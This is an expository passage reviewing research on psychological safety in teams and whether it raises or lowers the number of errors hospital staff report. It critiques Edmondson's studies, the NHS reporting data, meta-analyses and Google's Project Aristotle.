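The ratio depends heavily on what researchers count as an error. In the Sydney figures, the same staff at the same hospitals look about ten times as secretive when the count includes trivial errors. Researchers therefore can't use ratios from different studies to judge which hospital was more candid unless the studies used the same methods and definitions.

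Westbrook and colleagues used the same methods at both Sydney hospitals, and the one with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit. In Macquarie University's release, Westbrook says that in this instance more reports reflected a lower risk to patients. That fits the idea that better hospitals report more, but the comparison covers only two hospitals. If reports and errors were unrelated, the hospital with more reports would still have an even chance of having fewer errors.

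### Harmless events and injuries without an error

Audits are expensive, but hospitals that do without direct observation can miss most errors. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, reports that direct observation found 0.95 errors per patient day, while voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02. A hospital that has only reports can still learn something from what they describe.

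The share of reports about harmless events is one clue to how willing staff are to report errors, because near misses are easier to keep quiet about than injuries. At the children's hospitals, staff reported four of the seven harmful prescribing errors they noticed, compared with 25 of the 580 potentially serious ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but seven errors is a very small sample.

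Suppose a ward makes 10 harmful and 90 harmless errors, and its staff report 80 percent of the harmful ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The hospital receives 8 reports of harmful errors and 18 of harmless ones, so 69 percent of the reports are about harmless errors. If the ward makes twice as many errors of both kinds, the reports double to 16 and 36, and the share is still 69 percent. If staff instead become twice as likely to report harmless errors, the hospital receives 8 and 36 reports, and the share rises to 82 percent. When the count rises, a higher harmless share therefore points to more openness and a steady share to more errors.

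But other things also change the share. When the English trusts changed systems, it fell from 70.6 to 64.3 percent. Anyone who didn't know about the change would take the drop as a sign of growing secrecy or more dangerous care. A better team may also catch errors before they do harm, turning them into near misses, which raises the share even if nobody becomes more candid. The share is most useful as a clue within one hospital, under one set of rules, over a fairly short period.

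In Edmondson's study, injuries that involved no error gave some evidence against the objection that the highly rated units simply had different patients and drugs. But these injuries can't rule out that those units were less careful, because a nurse who misreads labels will give more wrong doses without causing more unforeseeable allergic reactions.

### Can reports compare English hospitals?

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined whether regulators in England were right to judge hospitals by their reporting rates. The study used 5,879,954 reports from acute hospitals over about a decade. For 2011, it compared each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions with its death rate, its patients' satisfaction and its staff's answers to a national survey. The researchers expected safer trusts to report more.

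The correlation between reporting and deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was −.01, and the correlation between reporting and patient satisfaction was .09. Neither was significant. These figures are much more precise than Edmondson's because the data covered up to 148 trusts, while hers covered eight units. The method that gave such wide intervals for her data gives an interval of about −.17 to .15 for the correlation with deaths.

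Reporting could still be related to safety. Dangerous hospitals have more errors to report, but staff at safe hospitals may be more willing to report them, so the two effects could cancel out. The death rate is also a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite a study in which it was only weakly associated with the share of deaths that better care could have prevented. In either case, a regulator who has only the reports can't tell a safe hospital from a dangerous one.

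The survey results somewhat support the idea that openness raises reporting. Trusts whose staff said the organization encouraged reporting had more reports (.26), and those whose staff said it punished people involved in incidents had fewer (−.18). Whether staff had seen an incident in the past month made no significant difference (.09). This is roughly what you would expect if reports depended more on the climate than on how many incidents people saw.

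All these correlations are small, however. A correlation of .26 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the trusts' ranks. Howell and colleagues tested nine survey questions, and only the result for encouragement remains significant after a strict correction for testing so many. Even the question of whether staff had reported an incident in the past month correlated only .18 with the reporting rate, so we can't infer much about their candor from the rate.

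The abstract also states that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer negligence claims per bed, but the paper's results do not support this. The correlation was −.15, with a p-value of .12, and the p-value was .49 in the regression that controlled for other factors.

Howell and colleagues recommend against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They cite an earlier comparison with patients' notes, in which the national reporting system contained only 5 percent of the errors that had harmed patients. If staff began to report 10 percent of harmful errors instead of 5, the count would double even if care stayed the same.

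NHS England gives similar advice about safety but is less cautious about culture. Its 2021 commentary tells readers not to interpret a rise in reports as a decline in safety, or a fall as an improvement. But it also states that increases reflect "an improved reporting culture", without giving the premises needed to infer candor from a high count. The later transition report more carefully attributes the yearly rise to what is "likely" a better recording culture and to accessibility. A form that is easier to find and fill in can bring in more reports without making anyone less afraid to report.

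## What psychological safety is and what it is not

The number of reports a hospital receives can't show whether its staff are afraid to admit mistakes, so someone has to ask them. Three years after the hospital paper, Edmondson (1999) published a questionnaire for this in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* and tested it at a furniture manufacturer.

Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning risks to how other people see and treat you. Someone who asks a basic question may look ignorant, and someone who admits an error may look incompetent and lose a promotion over it. On a psychologically safe team, people are confident, usually without thinking about it, that their colleagues won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up.

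*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis. They argued in 1965 that people need psychological safety before they can change how they work, and that people will try something new if those around them tolerate failure "without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt". In 1990 William Kahn used the idea to explain why some people engage fully in their jobs and others hold back. He defined it as feeling able to show and use one's self "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career".

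These earlier writers were mainly concerned with what an individual feels, while Edmondson made psychological safety a property of a team. A nurse may feel safe because she is senior or thick-skinned, but her ward is psychologically safe in Edmondson's sense only if her colleagues largely feel the same. Edmondson expected teammates to agree about how safe their team is because they have the same leader and see the same things happen. If someone admits a mistake in a meeting and the others respond with interest, everyone in the room sees evidence that it is safe to admit mistakes.

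### Seven statements and a team score

Edmondson's questionnaire has seven statements, which people rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Three describe an unsafe team: mistakes are often held against you, people sometimes reject others for being different, and it is difficult to ask for help. The other four describe a safe one: members can bring up tough problems, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine your efforts, and the team values your particular skills. The statement about mistakes gave a weak result in the hospital study.

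To score the answers, you first reverse the ratings of the three negative statements by subtracting each from 8, so a 6 for "mistakes are held against you" becomes a 2. A person's score is the average of the seven ratings, and a team's score is the average of its members' scores.

An average makes sense only if the statements measure roughly the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of statements *k* and the average correlation *r* between them:

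alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In Edmondson's data, the seven statements correlate at about .40 on average, which gives an alpha of .82. Researchers usually consider anything above .70 acceptable. But even with an alpha of .82, people can answer one statement very differently from the rest. Suppose everyone on a team gives the favorable answer of 6 to six of the statements, but says that mistakes are held against you, which scores a 2. The team's score is 5.4, slightly above the furniture company's average of 5.25. Anyone interested in hidden drug errors should therefore look at the answers to that statement separately.

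The other check is whether teammates agree with one another. If they don't, the team average describes nobody's belief in particular. Edmondson used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between teams rather than within them. It comes from a statistic called *F*, which would be about 1 if it made no difference which team a person belonged to, and from the number of people per team, *n*:

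intraclass correlation = (*F* − 1) / (*F* − 1 + *n*)

For psychological safety, *F* was 6.98 and *n* about 9.4, so the correlation was .39. Edmondson also asked how personally motivated people were to do their jobs well, which should depend on the person and not the team, and that correlation was .03. So teammates see psychological safety much more alike than they would by chance.

"Shared belief" still sounds stronger than the figure warrants, because about 60 percent of the variation was between people on the same team. Averaging over eight or nine people smooths out much of that variation, but a three-person team's score is much less reliable. The test also describes the whole set of teams, not any single one. A team where half the members score 7 and half score 3 has the same average as a team where everyone scores 5, so the average doesn't show that some people on the first team are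 probably keeping quiet.

### The furniture company

The manufacturer, which Edmondson calls Office Design Incorporated, had about 5,000 employees. She surveyed several kinds of teams, including sales, management, production and product development, and 427 people on 51 teams responded. They rated their team's psychological safety and its learning behavior, meaning how often the team looked for feedback, questioned its assumptions and took time to improve how it worked. To avoid relying on teams' opinions of themselves, she also asked two or three managers who received each team's work to rate its performance, and 135 managers replied.

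She expected psychological safety to improve performance indirectly. Feeling safe may lead people to ask for help or mention a fault, which may improve the chair they are building. Statisticians would call these learning behaviors a mediator, and she tested for mediation in three steps.

1. Teams with more learning behavior had better performance ratings. Each extra point on the learning scale went with 0.80 of a point on the managers' scale.
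2. Teams with more psychological safety had more learning behavior. Each extra point of safety went with 0.76 of a point of learning.
3. On its own, each extra point of safety went with 0.67 of a point of performance. Once learning behavior was in the same equation, that fell to 0.25, which was no longer statistically significant, while learning behavior kept a significant 0.60.

This is the pattern you would expect if safe teams perform better because they learn more. But an effect that is no longer significant may still exist. With 51 teams, the 0.25 estimate has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9, which includes the original 0.67. The effects of safety and learning behavior are also hard to separate, because the two correlated .80. Some of that correlation may come from the wording, since being "able to bring up problems" is close to "often speak up to test assumptions". But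 a factor analysis, which sorts statements by how their answers cluster, put the two scales in separate groups.

A bigger problem is that Edmondson surveyed everyone only once, so her data fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that doing well makes it easier for teams to be relaxed about mistakes. She acknowledges that the design can't show causation and suspects that safety and learning reinforce each other over time.

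Her interviews make the intended direction more plausible. Margie, a worker on a production team called the Stain Team, said that when people further down the line complained about drips on a part, the team thanked them and fixed it. Two years earlier, under another leader, the team would have looked for something the person complaining had done wrong. When team members were unsure about a part, they now asked outsiders to look at it without saying what worried them, to get an honest opinion.

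The Publications Team, which produced brochures for dealers, scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two other teams with the same job scored 5.0 and 5.9. Outside managers thought all three had about the same resources and support. One member of the Publications Team said that its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

Edmondson chose these teams for interview because their survey scores for learning behavior were unusually high or low, so the stories can't count as an independent test. They do show what people meant by their answers, which is hard to tell from the scores alone.

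### What people confuse it with

Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety. Frazier and colleagues cite Edmondson's 2004 distinction between them: trusting people means giving them the benefit of the doubt, while feeling psychologically safe means expecting them to give it to you. A junior surgeon may trust a senior colleague enough to let him operate on her child, yet not tell him about a stitch she botched, because he would tell other colleagues.

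Psychological safety is easier to distinguish from trust in theory than in the data. Edmondson's definition of a safe climate includes trust and respect, and she concedes that the 1999 survey couldn't conclusively separate psychological safety from related ideas, especially trust.

Confidence in one's own skill is easier to separate from psychological safety. A programmer who is sure she can repair anything she breaks may repair it and tell no one, while a nervous beginner on a kind team asks questions all day. Explaining how seldom questions came up on the unhappy Publications Team, one member told Edmondson, "I'm pretty confident in what I do and I do it."

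Edmondson measured team efficacy, which is members' confidence that the team can do its job, and found that it correlated .50 with psychological safety. When she put both into one equation, only safety predicted how members rated their own team's learning. Efficacy had a small but statistically significant effect when outsiders rated the learning, so confidence may matter too, though apparently less.

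A close-knit team can be a bad place to admit a mistake. An ambulance crew might have worked together for twelve years and go on holiday together, yet say nothing when one member starts to misread doses. The others don't want to hurt him, and he can't bear to let them down by admitting it. Edmondson cites research on groupthink, in which members of a cohesive group stop challenging one another, as a reason not to equate cohesion with psychological safety. The same caution applies to the tired pilots in the NASA simulator, who had become familiar with each other over their recent days together. Familiarity may make it easier for people to correct each other, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

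Friendliness can also mislead people about psychological safety. Suppose an analyst in a pleasant office admits that last month's figures were wrong. Everyone is nice about it, but her manager quietly gives the figures to somebody else from then on. Colleagues who notice will probably be less willing to admit their own mistakes. A restaurant kitchen where the cooks swear at each other may be safer, if a cook who shouts that he has ruined the sauce is handed a clean pan and nobody holds the mistake against him.

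Psychological safety also differs from job security. A professor with tenure can't easily lose her job, but she may dread being laughed at in the department seminar and so never present a result that failed. A temporary worker with three weeks left on his contract may readily tell his team that he deleted the wrong file. Edmondson thought that teams could provide some psychological safety as jobs became less secure. The two overlap when someone could lose their job over a mistake, which is why Kahn's definition mentions career. Few people will feel safe admitting an error if the last person who did so was fired.

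Psychological safety also doesn't make people ethical. Frazier and colleagues mention a study by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. Suggesting that the team cheat is an interpersonal risk too, and psychological safety makes it easier to take. Edmondson did not mean by the term that any behavior is acceptable.

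### What the pooled studies found

A study of one furniture company is limited evidence. Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples, with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They averaged the correlations between psychological safety and various outcomes, separately for studies of individuals' perceptions and studies of teams.

| Outcome | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | .62 | .52 |
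| Information sharing | .52 | .50 |
| Satisfaction | .53 | .69 |
| Work engagement | .45 | .44 |
| Task performance | .43 | .29 |
| Voice (suggesting improvements) | .31 | too few studies |
| Creativity | .13 | .29 |

Frazier and colleagues corrected these figures for unreliable questionnaires. Noise in the answers weakens any correlation, so they estimated what each correlation would have been without the noise. For psychological safety and learning behavior in teams, the correction raised the average correlation from the observed .42 to an estimated .52.

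The link with learning is among the strongest in the table, as Edmondson's theory predicts. The link with voice is weaker, which fits the theory a little less well, because safety is supposed to make speaking up possible. One possible explanation is that researchers often ask a supervisor how much an employee speaks up, and the supervisor doesn't hear everything. None of the outcomes is a count of disclosed errors, so the table doesn't directly show whether psychologically safe hospital units report more of them.

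Results also vary widely around these averages. For learning behavior in teams, chance differences between samples explain only about 35 percent of the variation, so the true relationship probably differs a lot from place to place. Culture may be one reason. The correlation with task performance was .78 in countries with a strong preference for clear rules and predictability, compared with .29 elsewhere, but the .78 figure comes from just four samples. Most of the research comes from English-speaking Western countries.

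### One person, one questionnaire

In most of these studies, the same person rated both psychological safety and the outcome. Only 13 percent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected used different sources for the two measures. Someone who is happy at work may rate everything high, and someone who has just argued with the boss may rate everything low. If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated ratings, the ratings will correlate at .20.

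Edmondson's results give some idea of how much a correlation can be inflated when the same people rate both measures. Psychological safety correlated .80 with learning behavior when team members rated both, and .60 when outside managers rated the learning. Inflation may not explain the whole drop, because a manager who sees only a team's finished work misses much of how it learns. Edmondson averaged the answers within each team, which cancels out individual moods but not a mood the whole team shares after a bad month.

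Across the pooled studies, correlations were 27 percent higher when the same people answered everything at one time than when researchers collected the measures from different sources at different times. A true correlation of .40 would appear as about .51. That exaggeration is substantial, but most of the observed correlation would still be real.

The results for performance are more worrying. Among individuals, psychological safety correlated .40 with performance when someone rated it subjectively but only .07 when researchers used an objective measure, which is a problem for the claim that psychological safety makes individuals perform better. Some of those objective measures were students' course results, which may have little to do with how safe anyone feels. For teams, the two kinds of measure did not clearly differ. Published studies also reported much higher correlations with individuals'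 task performance than unpublished ones (.54 against .19), which suggests that disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) raise an objection in *Psychological safety and patient safety* that better timing won't fix. When health workers rate "this team", nobody knows which team they have in mind. A nurse could mean the other nurses on the night shift, everyone on the ward including the surgeons, or the people who were in the operating room that morning. If she would rate the first group 6 and the second 3, her answer depends on which one she pictured, and the ward's average mixes ratings of different groups. This is a serious problem for hospitals, where people move between groups several times a day, but less of one for the 1999 study, in which the company listed its teams beforehand and most members filled in the survey around a team meeting.

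Montgomery and colleagues also note that alpha is sometimes low for these questionnaires. They suggest that the components of psychological safety don't always occur together, so a single score may be the wrong way to describe a team.

Psychological safety scores may also change within weeks. In one study that Frazier and colleagues cite, people's ratings six weeks apart correlated only .27. If that is typical, a hospital that surveys its staff in January knows little about how safe they feel in March.

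The research relies almost entirely on self-report. According to a summary of *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, which searched the literature in October 2021, all 217 studies in the review used self-report and none observed behavior. Self-report is a reasonable way to measure a belief, but employees who are afraid to admit a mistake may also be afraid to write that mistakes are held against them, particularly if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. The worst teams could then look better than they are, the same problem Edmondson found with error counts.

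### Project Aristotle

Much of the term's fame outside universities comes from Google. In a project called Aristotle, the company's researchers tried to find out what makes its teams effective. Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) describes their study of 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales, with a median of nine members.

The researchers first had to decide what "effective" meant. They considered counting lines of code and bugs fixed, but Google's leaders saw that more code isn't necessarily better, and that a team that fixes more bugs may have created more of them. Counts of reported errors can mislead in the same way. The researchers settled on ratings by executives, team leaders and team members, plus sales against quarterly targets.

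The researchers then ran more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables, from personality and length of service to whether people felt safe expressing a different opinion. Five factors stood out, in this order: psychological safety, dependability, structure and clarity, the meaning people found in their work, and the work's impact. Members' individual performance, seniority, team size and sitting in the same office made no significant difference.

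When researchers test hundreds of variables, some will look important by chance. If 200 of them had nothing to do with effectiveness, about ten would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. Google's researchers reduced this risk by looking for factors that mattered across several measures of effectiveness and different kinds of teams. But three of the four effectiveness measures were opinions, and when team members rated both their team's culture and its effectiveness, a good mood could raise both ratings.

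Google warns that the factors it ruled out may matter elsewhere, and mentions outside research in which smaller teams did better. Because Google hires selectively, its employees may differ too little in ability for individual performance to show an effect.

This was an internal study, and Google decided what to publish. It released the ranking, a discussion guide and some survey statements, including a reversed version of Edmondson's statement about mistakes. Google reports that executives rated people on teams with a stronger culture as effective twice as often, but it gives no effect sizes for the five factors, so outsiders can't tell how much more psychological safety mattered than dependability. The project is decent evidence that psychological safety mattered at Google, and its findings agree with the pooled studies, but people who cite it as proof that safety is the most important thing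 about any team go well beyond what Google showed.

Google also made a tool for teams to rate themselves and discuss the results. In a separate post about this research, Google reported that more than 3,000 employees on 300 teams had used the tool in a year. Psychological safety ratings rose 6 percent on teams that adopted a new habit, such as opening each meeting with a risk someone had taken that week. The post doesn't compare these teams with similar ones randomly assigned to carry on as before, and teams that volunteer may have been improving anyway. They had also just spent weeks talking about taking risks, which could change how people answer a survey without changing what happens when one of them makes a mistake.

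## Whether psychological safety raises or lowers reported errors

According to the questionnaires, people on psychologically safe teams learn more and share more information. But a hospital can't infer from this whether those teams will report more errors or fewer, and there is a decent argument for each.

If people are less afraid to admit mistakes, they will disclose more of the errors they notice, and the number of reported errors will rise. But hospitals collect reports to prevent later errors. If a nurse reports that she nearly gave the wrong drug because two boxes look alike, and the ward moves one of them to another shelf, fewer people will mix them up and staff will eventually have fewer errors to report.

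Psychological safety could first raise and then lower the number of reported errors on the same ward. Suppose staff make 100 errors a year and report 20 of them. Then a new manager makes it safe to admit mistakes. Staff now report 40 percent of errors, and what they learn cuts the number of errors they make by a fifth each year, which is an optimistic assumption.

| Year | Errors made | Errors reported |
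|---|---|---|
| Before the new manager | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 |
| 3 | 64 | 26 |
| 4 | 51 | 20 |
| 5 | 41 | 16 |

A researcher who compared this ward with an unchanged neighbor would find that the safer ward reported twice as many errors in year 1, the same number in year 4, and fewer in year 5. Most of the hospital studies measure psychological safety only once, on wards that may have been safe for a month or a decade. They could therefore get any result even if both predictions were right, which makes the theory hard to refute.

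### What nurses say about reporting

The simplest way to study disclosure is to ask people whether they would report an error. For *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership*, Lee and Dahinten (2021) surveyed 526 nurses at three large South Korean hospitals. The nurses rated Edmondson's seven statements and said how often they would report their own or other people's errors.

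Nurses who felt safer were more inclined to report errors, but the correlation was only .23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. After Lee and Dahinten adjusted for the nurses' age, their time on the unit and how open and available they found their manager, each extra point of psychological safety on a five-point scale was associated with an intention to report that was 0.19 points higher.

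Psychological safety was much more closely related to speaking up about patient safety (.52). Speaking up and the intention to report errors correlated only .32, so a nurse who readily questions a colleague's dose won't necessarily file an error report afterwards.

Bayer, Turan and Altunkeser (2026), in *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses*, found a stronger relationship among 295 nurses in the emergency departments of two hospitals in Ankara. They asked how often staff report mistakes, not whether they intend to. One question covered mistakes that someone catches before they reach the patient, and the other covered mistakes that reach the patient but do no harm. The answers correlated .51 with psychological safety.

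This sounds closer to real behavior, but it is still a nurse's impression of how often reporting happens. She also rated psychological safety on the same form, so her mood that day could affect both answers. Bayer and colleagues ran a common check for this problem, which tests whether a single factor accounts for more than half of the variation in all the answers. The factor accounted for 40 percent, but they acknowledge that passing the check doesn't rule the problem out.

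Neither study compared the nurses' answers with the hospitals' records. Montgomery and colleagues cite research by Kaldjian's team that found a gap between intending to report an error and actually reporting it, even in teaching hospitals. The surveys are therefore modest evidence that psychological safety makes people more willing to disclose errors, but they can't show whether wards later make fewer errors.

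### What hospitals find in their incident reports

Studies that count actual reports find the opposite relationship more often. Montgomery and colleagues describe one by Brimhall's team (2023), which covered 318 employees in 47 workgroups at a non-profit hospital. Groups with higher psychological safety had fewer reported medical errors. Safe groups may discuss their mistakes and stop repeating them, or they may discuss them without formally reporting them. A run of errors could also make a group feel less safe.

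A larger study measured what nurses do about errors instead of how safe they feel. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) asked 1,685 nurses on 125 units of 13 Catholic hospitals in the United States to rate nine statements about their unit, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them." They call this behavior safety organizing. It is roughly what psychological safety is supposed to make possible. Vogus and Sutcliffe then counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff reported over the next six months on the 94 units that supplied this information.

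Units that did more safety organizing reported fewer errors. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about half as many reported medication errors and 47 percent fewer reported falls. Units seldom differ by a whole point, though. In a closely related sample, the typical spread was about a third of a point, which would correspond to roughly a fifth fewer reported medication errors.

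The same analysis measured trust in the nurse manager with two statements about whether the manager is fair and honest. With safety organizing held constant, each extra point of trust was associated with 22 percent more reported medication errors but no significant difference in reported falls. This pattern would be expected if trust made nurses more willing to report, because a wrong dose is easier to keep quiet about than a fall. Safety organizing was associated with fewer reports of both kinds, which is consistent with a real reduction in accidents. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to supporting both predictions in the same hospitals.

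I wouldn't rely too heavily on this, because the estimates for trust are imprecise enough that the difference between medication errors and falls could be chance. The estimates also depend on the statistical adjustments. A second paper, Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (2007), covers 78 units from the same hospital system in the same months. Before any adjustment, reported errors had a correlation of .04 with trust in the manager and −.18 with safety organizing, and neither is statistically significant. The near-zero correlation for trust could mean that trust has two opposite effects that cancel out, or that it has no effect.

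Vogus and Sutcliffe anticipated the objection that their counts might measure staff's willingness to report errors. They reasoned that if good units report more, units with many reports should also look good on other measures of safety. They asked nurse managers to rate their own units' safety, and managers gave lower ratings to units with more reported errors. The weakness of this check is that nurse managers usually know about their unit's incident reports. A manager who has just read 20 of them may well rate her unit as less safe, whether her staff make more errors or just report more of them.

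The second paper also cites earlier findings that reporting systems capture only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors. If two wards make the same number of errors, but staff report 10 percent of them on one ward and 8 percent on the other, the second ward will have a fifth fewer reports. That gap is about as large as the typical difference associated with safety organizing.

Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, used a much broader sample of 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected American hospitals to test whether a good learning climate weakens the link between difficult working conditions and medication errors. A summary by a US government agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (2011), describes climate as "directly correlated" with the error rate. This doesn't make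 clear whether better climates went with more errors or fewer, though the study is sometimes cited as showing fewer. The summary is clearer that, among units with a poor climate, those where registered nurses made up a smaller share of the staff reported more errors. Since all the units in that comparison had a poor climate, this is mainly a finding about staffing.

*Nurses' Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors* (Flynn, Liang and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 686 nurses on 82 units in New Jersey. The nurses were asked how often they did four things that catch errors, such as comparing the medication record with the patient's record at the start of a shift. Scores ranged from 4 to 20, and each extra point was associated with 0.19 fewer reported errors per thousand patient days, against an average of 1.42. Nurses did more of this checking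 where managers were supportive and doctors were collegial, but the quality of the working environment had no significant direct relationship with the number of errors. These figures suggest that a better working environment would not make a ward much safer unless nurses also did the checks.

Error counts also depend on what researchers include. Flynn and colleagues counted only errors that reached the patient, and Vogus and Sutcliffe counted doses that nurses had given wrongly. Edmondson included near misses. If a pharmacist phones a doctor about a dangerous order and the doctor corrects it, the prevented error could add to Edmondson's count but not to Flynn's. A ward that is good at catching errors could therefore have a high count in Edmondson's study and a low one in Flynn's, even if its staff are equally candid in both.

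Disclosing an error also took more effort in the later studies, where somebody had to decide to file a report. Edmondson's colleagues had come to each unit every day, asked about errors and promised confidentiality. This difference could easily reverse the result if people on good units are happy to talk about a mistake but see no need to write it down.

Pooling the studies doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, found six studies of medication errors, four of which linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer errors. But only two of the six used incident data, and only one of those found fewer errors on units with a better safety culture. The other four mostly measured what nurses believed about error rates.

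### Near misses and the doctors who didn't file

Near misses should be a good test of willingness to report, since nobody was hurt and staying quiet is easy. Olivia Jung, a health policy researcher, and her colleagues gave 78 staff of a hospital's radiation oncology department five versions of a story about a patient with a cardiac pacemaker. Radiation can damage a pacemaker, so staff need to know that a patient has one before treatment. Care went normally in one version, three versions described a near miss, and in one the patient was harmed. The near misses ranged from one in which the patient could have been harmed to one in which the patient almost was.

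Staff who felt safer were more willing to report the harmful event, and the odds of greater willingness rose by a factor of 1.96. The factor was 1.60 for the two near misses that came closest to harm. Psychological safety made no significant difference for the most distant near miss or for normal care. Montgomery and colleagues summarize the pattern as an effect that grew as the event came closer to harm. The direction is clear enough, but with 78 people the estimates overlap a lot, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

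Staff were also more willing to report a near miss if they saw it as a failure. Someone who thinks the system worked because the error was caught sees nothing to report, and feeling safer won't change that. A hospital that wants staff to report near misses that were far from causing harm probably has to explain why they matter.

The share of reported events that were harmless may not reliably show how open people are. If psychological safety mostly affects reports of events that did harm or nearly did, that share could stay the same or even fall as people become more open.

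The answers to these stories still showed only what people intended to do. Jung and colleagues' *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (2023) linked survey answers to actual reports in a radiation oncology department, probably the same one, since both had 127 staff. The department used a national web-based system where anyone could submit an error, a near miss or a suggestion. A committee from all the professions discussed the submissions every week.

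The attending physicians, the senior doctors, felt the most psychologically safe, averaging 5.68 on a seven-point scale, and filed the fewest reports. The radiation therapists, who deliver the treatment, felt least safe, at 3.56, and filed 1.35 reports each over the year. Physicists and dosimetrists, who plan and check the radiation doses, also scored low and filed 1.78 each.

Interviews with 24 members of the department suggest why. Physicians could get a problem fixed by talking to someone. One said they would take a big issue straight to the manager because that was quicker than the form. People lower in the hierarchy used the form because they didn't expect anyone to listen otherwise. One nurse told Jung and colleagues that staff turned to it when their frustrations weren't "getting heard." A physicist mentioned a joke that the system was there for therapists to vent.

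A third possibility, besides more disclosure and fewer errors, is that people who feel safe raise problems in person instead of reporting them. The number of reports would then fall even though nobody was hiding anything and the number of errors hadn't changed. The therapists felt much less safe speaking up than the physicians did, but a safety officer who saw only the reports would think the therapists were more open.

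The comparison is between professions, though, not teams. Therapists and physicists handle the treatment itself, so they presumably see more of what goes wrong with it. Jung and colleagues also had to leave out the 36 percent of reports that were anonymous. The real difference between professions was larger if frightened staff prefer to report anonymously, but smaller if physicians do. Many of the reports also concerned things like a wet floor or a scheduling problem, which take less courage to report than your own mistake.

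### Nine studies and no clear answer

Montgomery and colleagues examined the wider question of whether psychological safety improves patient safety. They searched eight databases for studies published up to February 2024 and excluded those that relied on staff's own ratings of patient safety. Only nine studies remained, eight of them from the United States, and 88 percent of the participants were nurses.

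Five of the nine studies found a significant relationship, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence was unclear. That seems right, because the studies measured very different things and their results differed in direction, so the five findings don't really support any single claim. Some studies counted reported errors, while others tracked infections, staff injuries or whether nurses gave drugs on time. In one of the five, psychiatric units with lower psychological safety used physical restraint more, and units with higher psychological safety locked patients in seclusion more, so it is hard to say which were safer.

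The review also contains inconsistencies. In one passage it states that psychological safety had a negative relationship with reported treatment errors in a study by Leroy and colleagues, but that study's abstract reports a positive one, and elsewhere the review cites the same study for the idea that safer teams report more. The review's abstract also lists infections and other problems in patients on ventilators as significantly related to psychological safety, while its text says they were not. With the sign for Leroy corrected, psychological safety had a significant positive relationship with the number of reported errors in the study by Leroy's team and a significant negative one in the study by Brimhall's team.

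The null results are also hard to interpret. Gilmartin and colleagues studied a checklist for inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein, in American veterans' hospitals between 2008 and 2011. The checklist covers steps such as washing hands and wearing a mask. Psychological safety did not differ significantly in any of the four years between units that recorded more missed steps and units that recorded fewer. But a unit may record few missed steps because its doctors are careful, or because its nurses are reluctant to record what doctors miss. If psychological safety makes doctors more careful and nurses more honest, the effects could cancel out. Gilmartin's team also suspected that nurses who feared blame had chosen the neutral answer to the single question about psychological safety.

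### What would separate the predictions

Of the studies in the review, the one by Ridley and colleagues comes closest to following both errors and reporting over time. They trained the staff of cardiac and chest operating rooms in teamwork and surveyed them at the start, when 73 people took part, and again after six and twelve months. Errors tended to fall, but reporting didn't rise significantly. The researchers speculated that staff were now talking to each other more and no longer saw the point of reporting minor errors to the hospital, much like the physicians in Jung's department.

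This result is more useful than a single count because it distinguishes errors from reports. But it can't show the effect of psychological safety, because the teams' psychological safety scores didn't change significantly. Daily ratings of how comfortable people felt speaking up did improve. Perhaps the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough, or perhaps people got better at the conversations they had practiced without changing their general view of the team. The fall in errors was also only a trend and might have happened without the training.

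A better study would have auditors count errors using the same methods throughout, without relying on staff reports. It would also establish which of those errors staff had noticed and which they had reported. The three explanations would then imply different results.

| If psychological safety mainly leads to | Errors found by auditors | Share of noticed errors reported | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
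| More disclosure | Steady | Rises | Rises |
| More disclosure, then learning | Fall over time | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Talking instead of filing | Steady or falling | Falls | Falls |

The number of reports falls in two of these cases, and a hospital can tell them apart only by using the other columns. If audited errors fall while staff keep reporting a high share of the errors they notice, the hospital has good evidence of learning. If both shares and reports fall, the auditors would need to ask staff whether they are now discussing errors in person or hiding them again.

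The study also has to deliberately change psychological safety, because otherwise a run of bad luck could lower both the scores and the safety record. A group of hospitals could train its ward managers in random order, with a few wards starting every six months, and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. The auditors shouldn't know which wards had started. The study would have to run for several years, because data from the first year alone would mostly reflect the rise in disclosure and could easily miss the learning.

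Following wards for longer doesn't guarantee an answer. AHRQ PSNet's *Nurse staffing and medication errors* describes how researchers used a more elaborate statistical model to track staffing and errors over time, but didn't find the relationship they expected.

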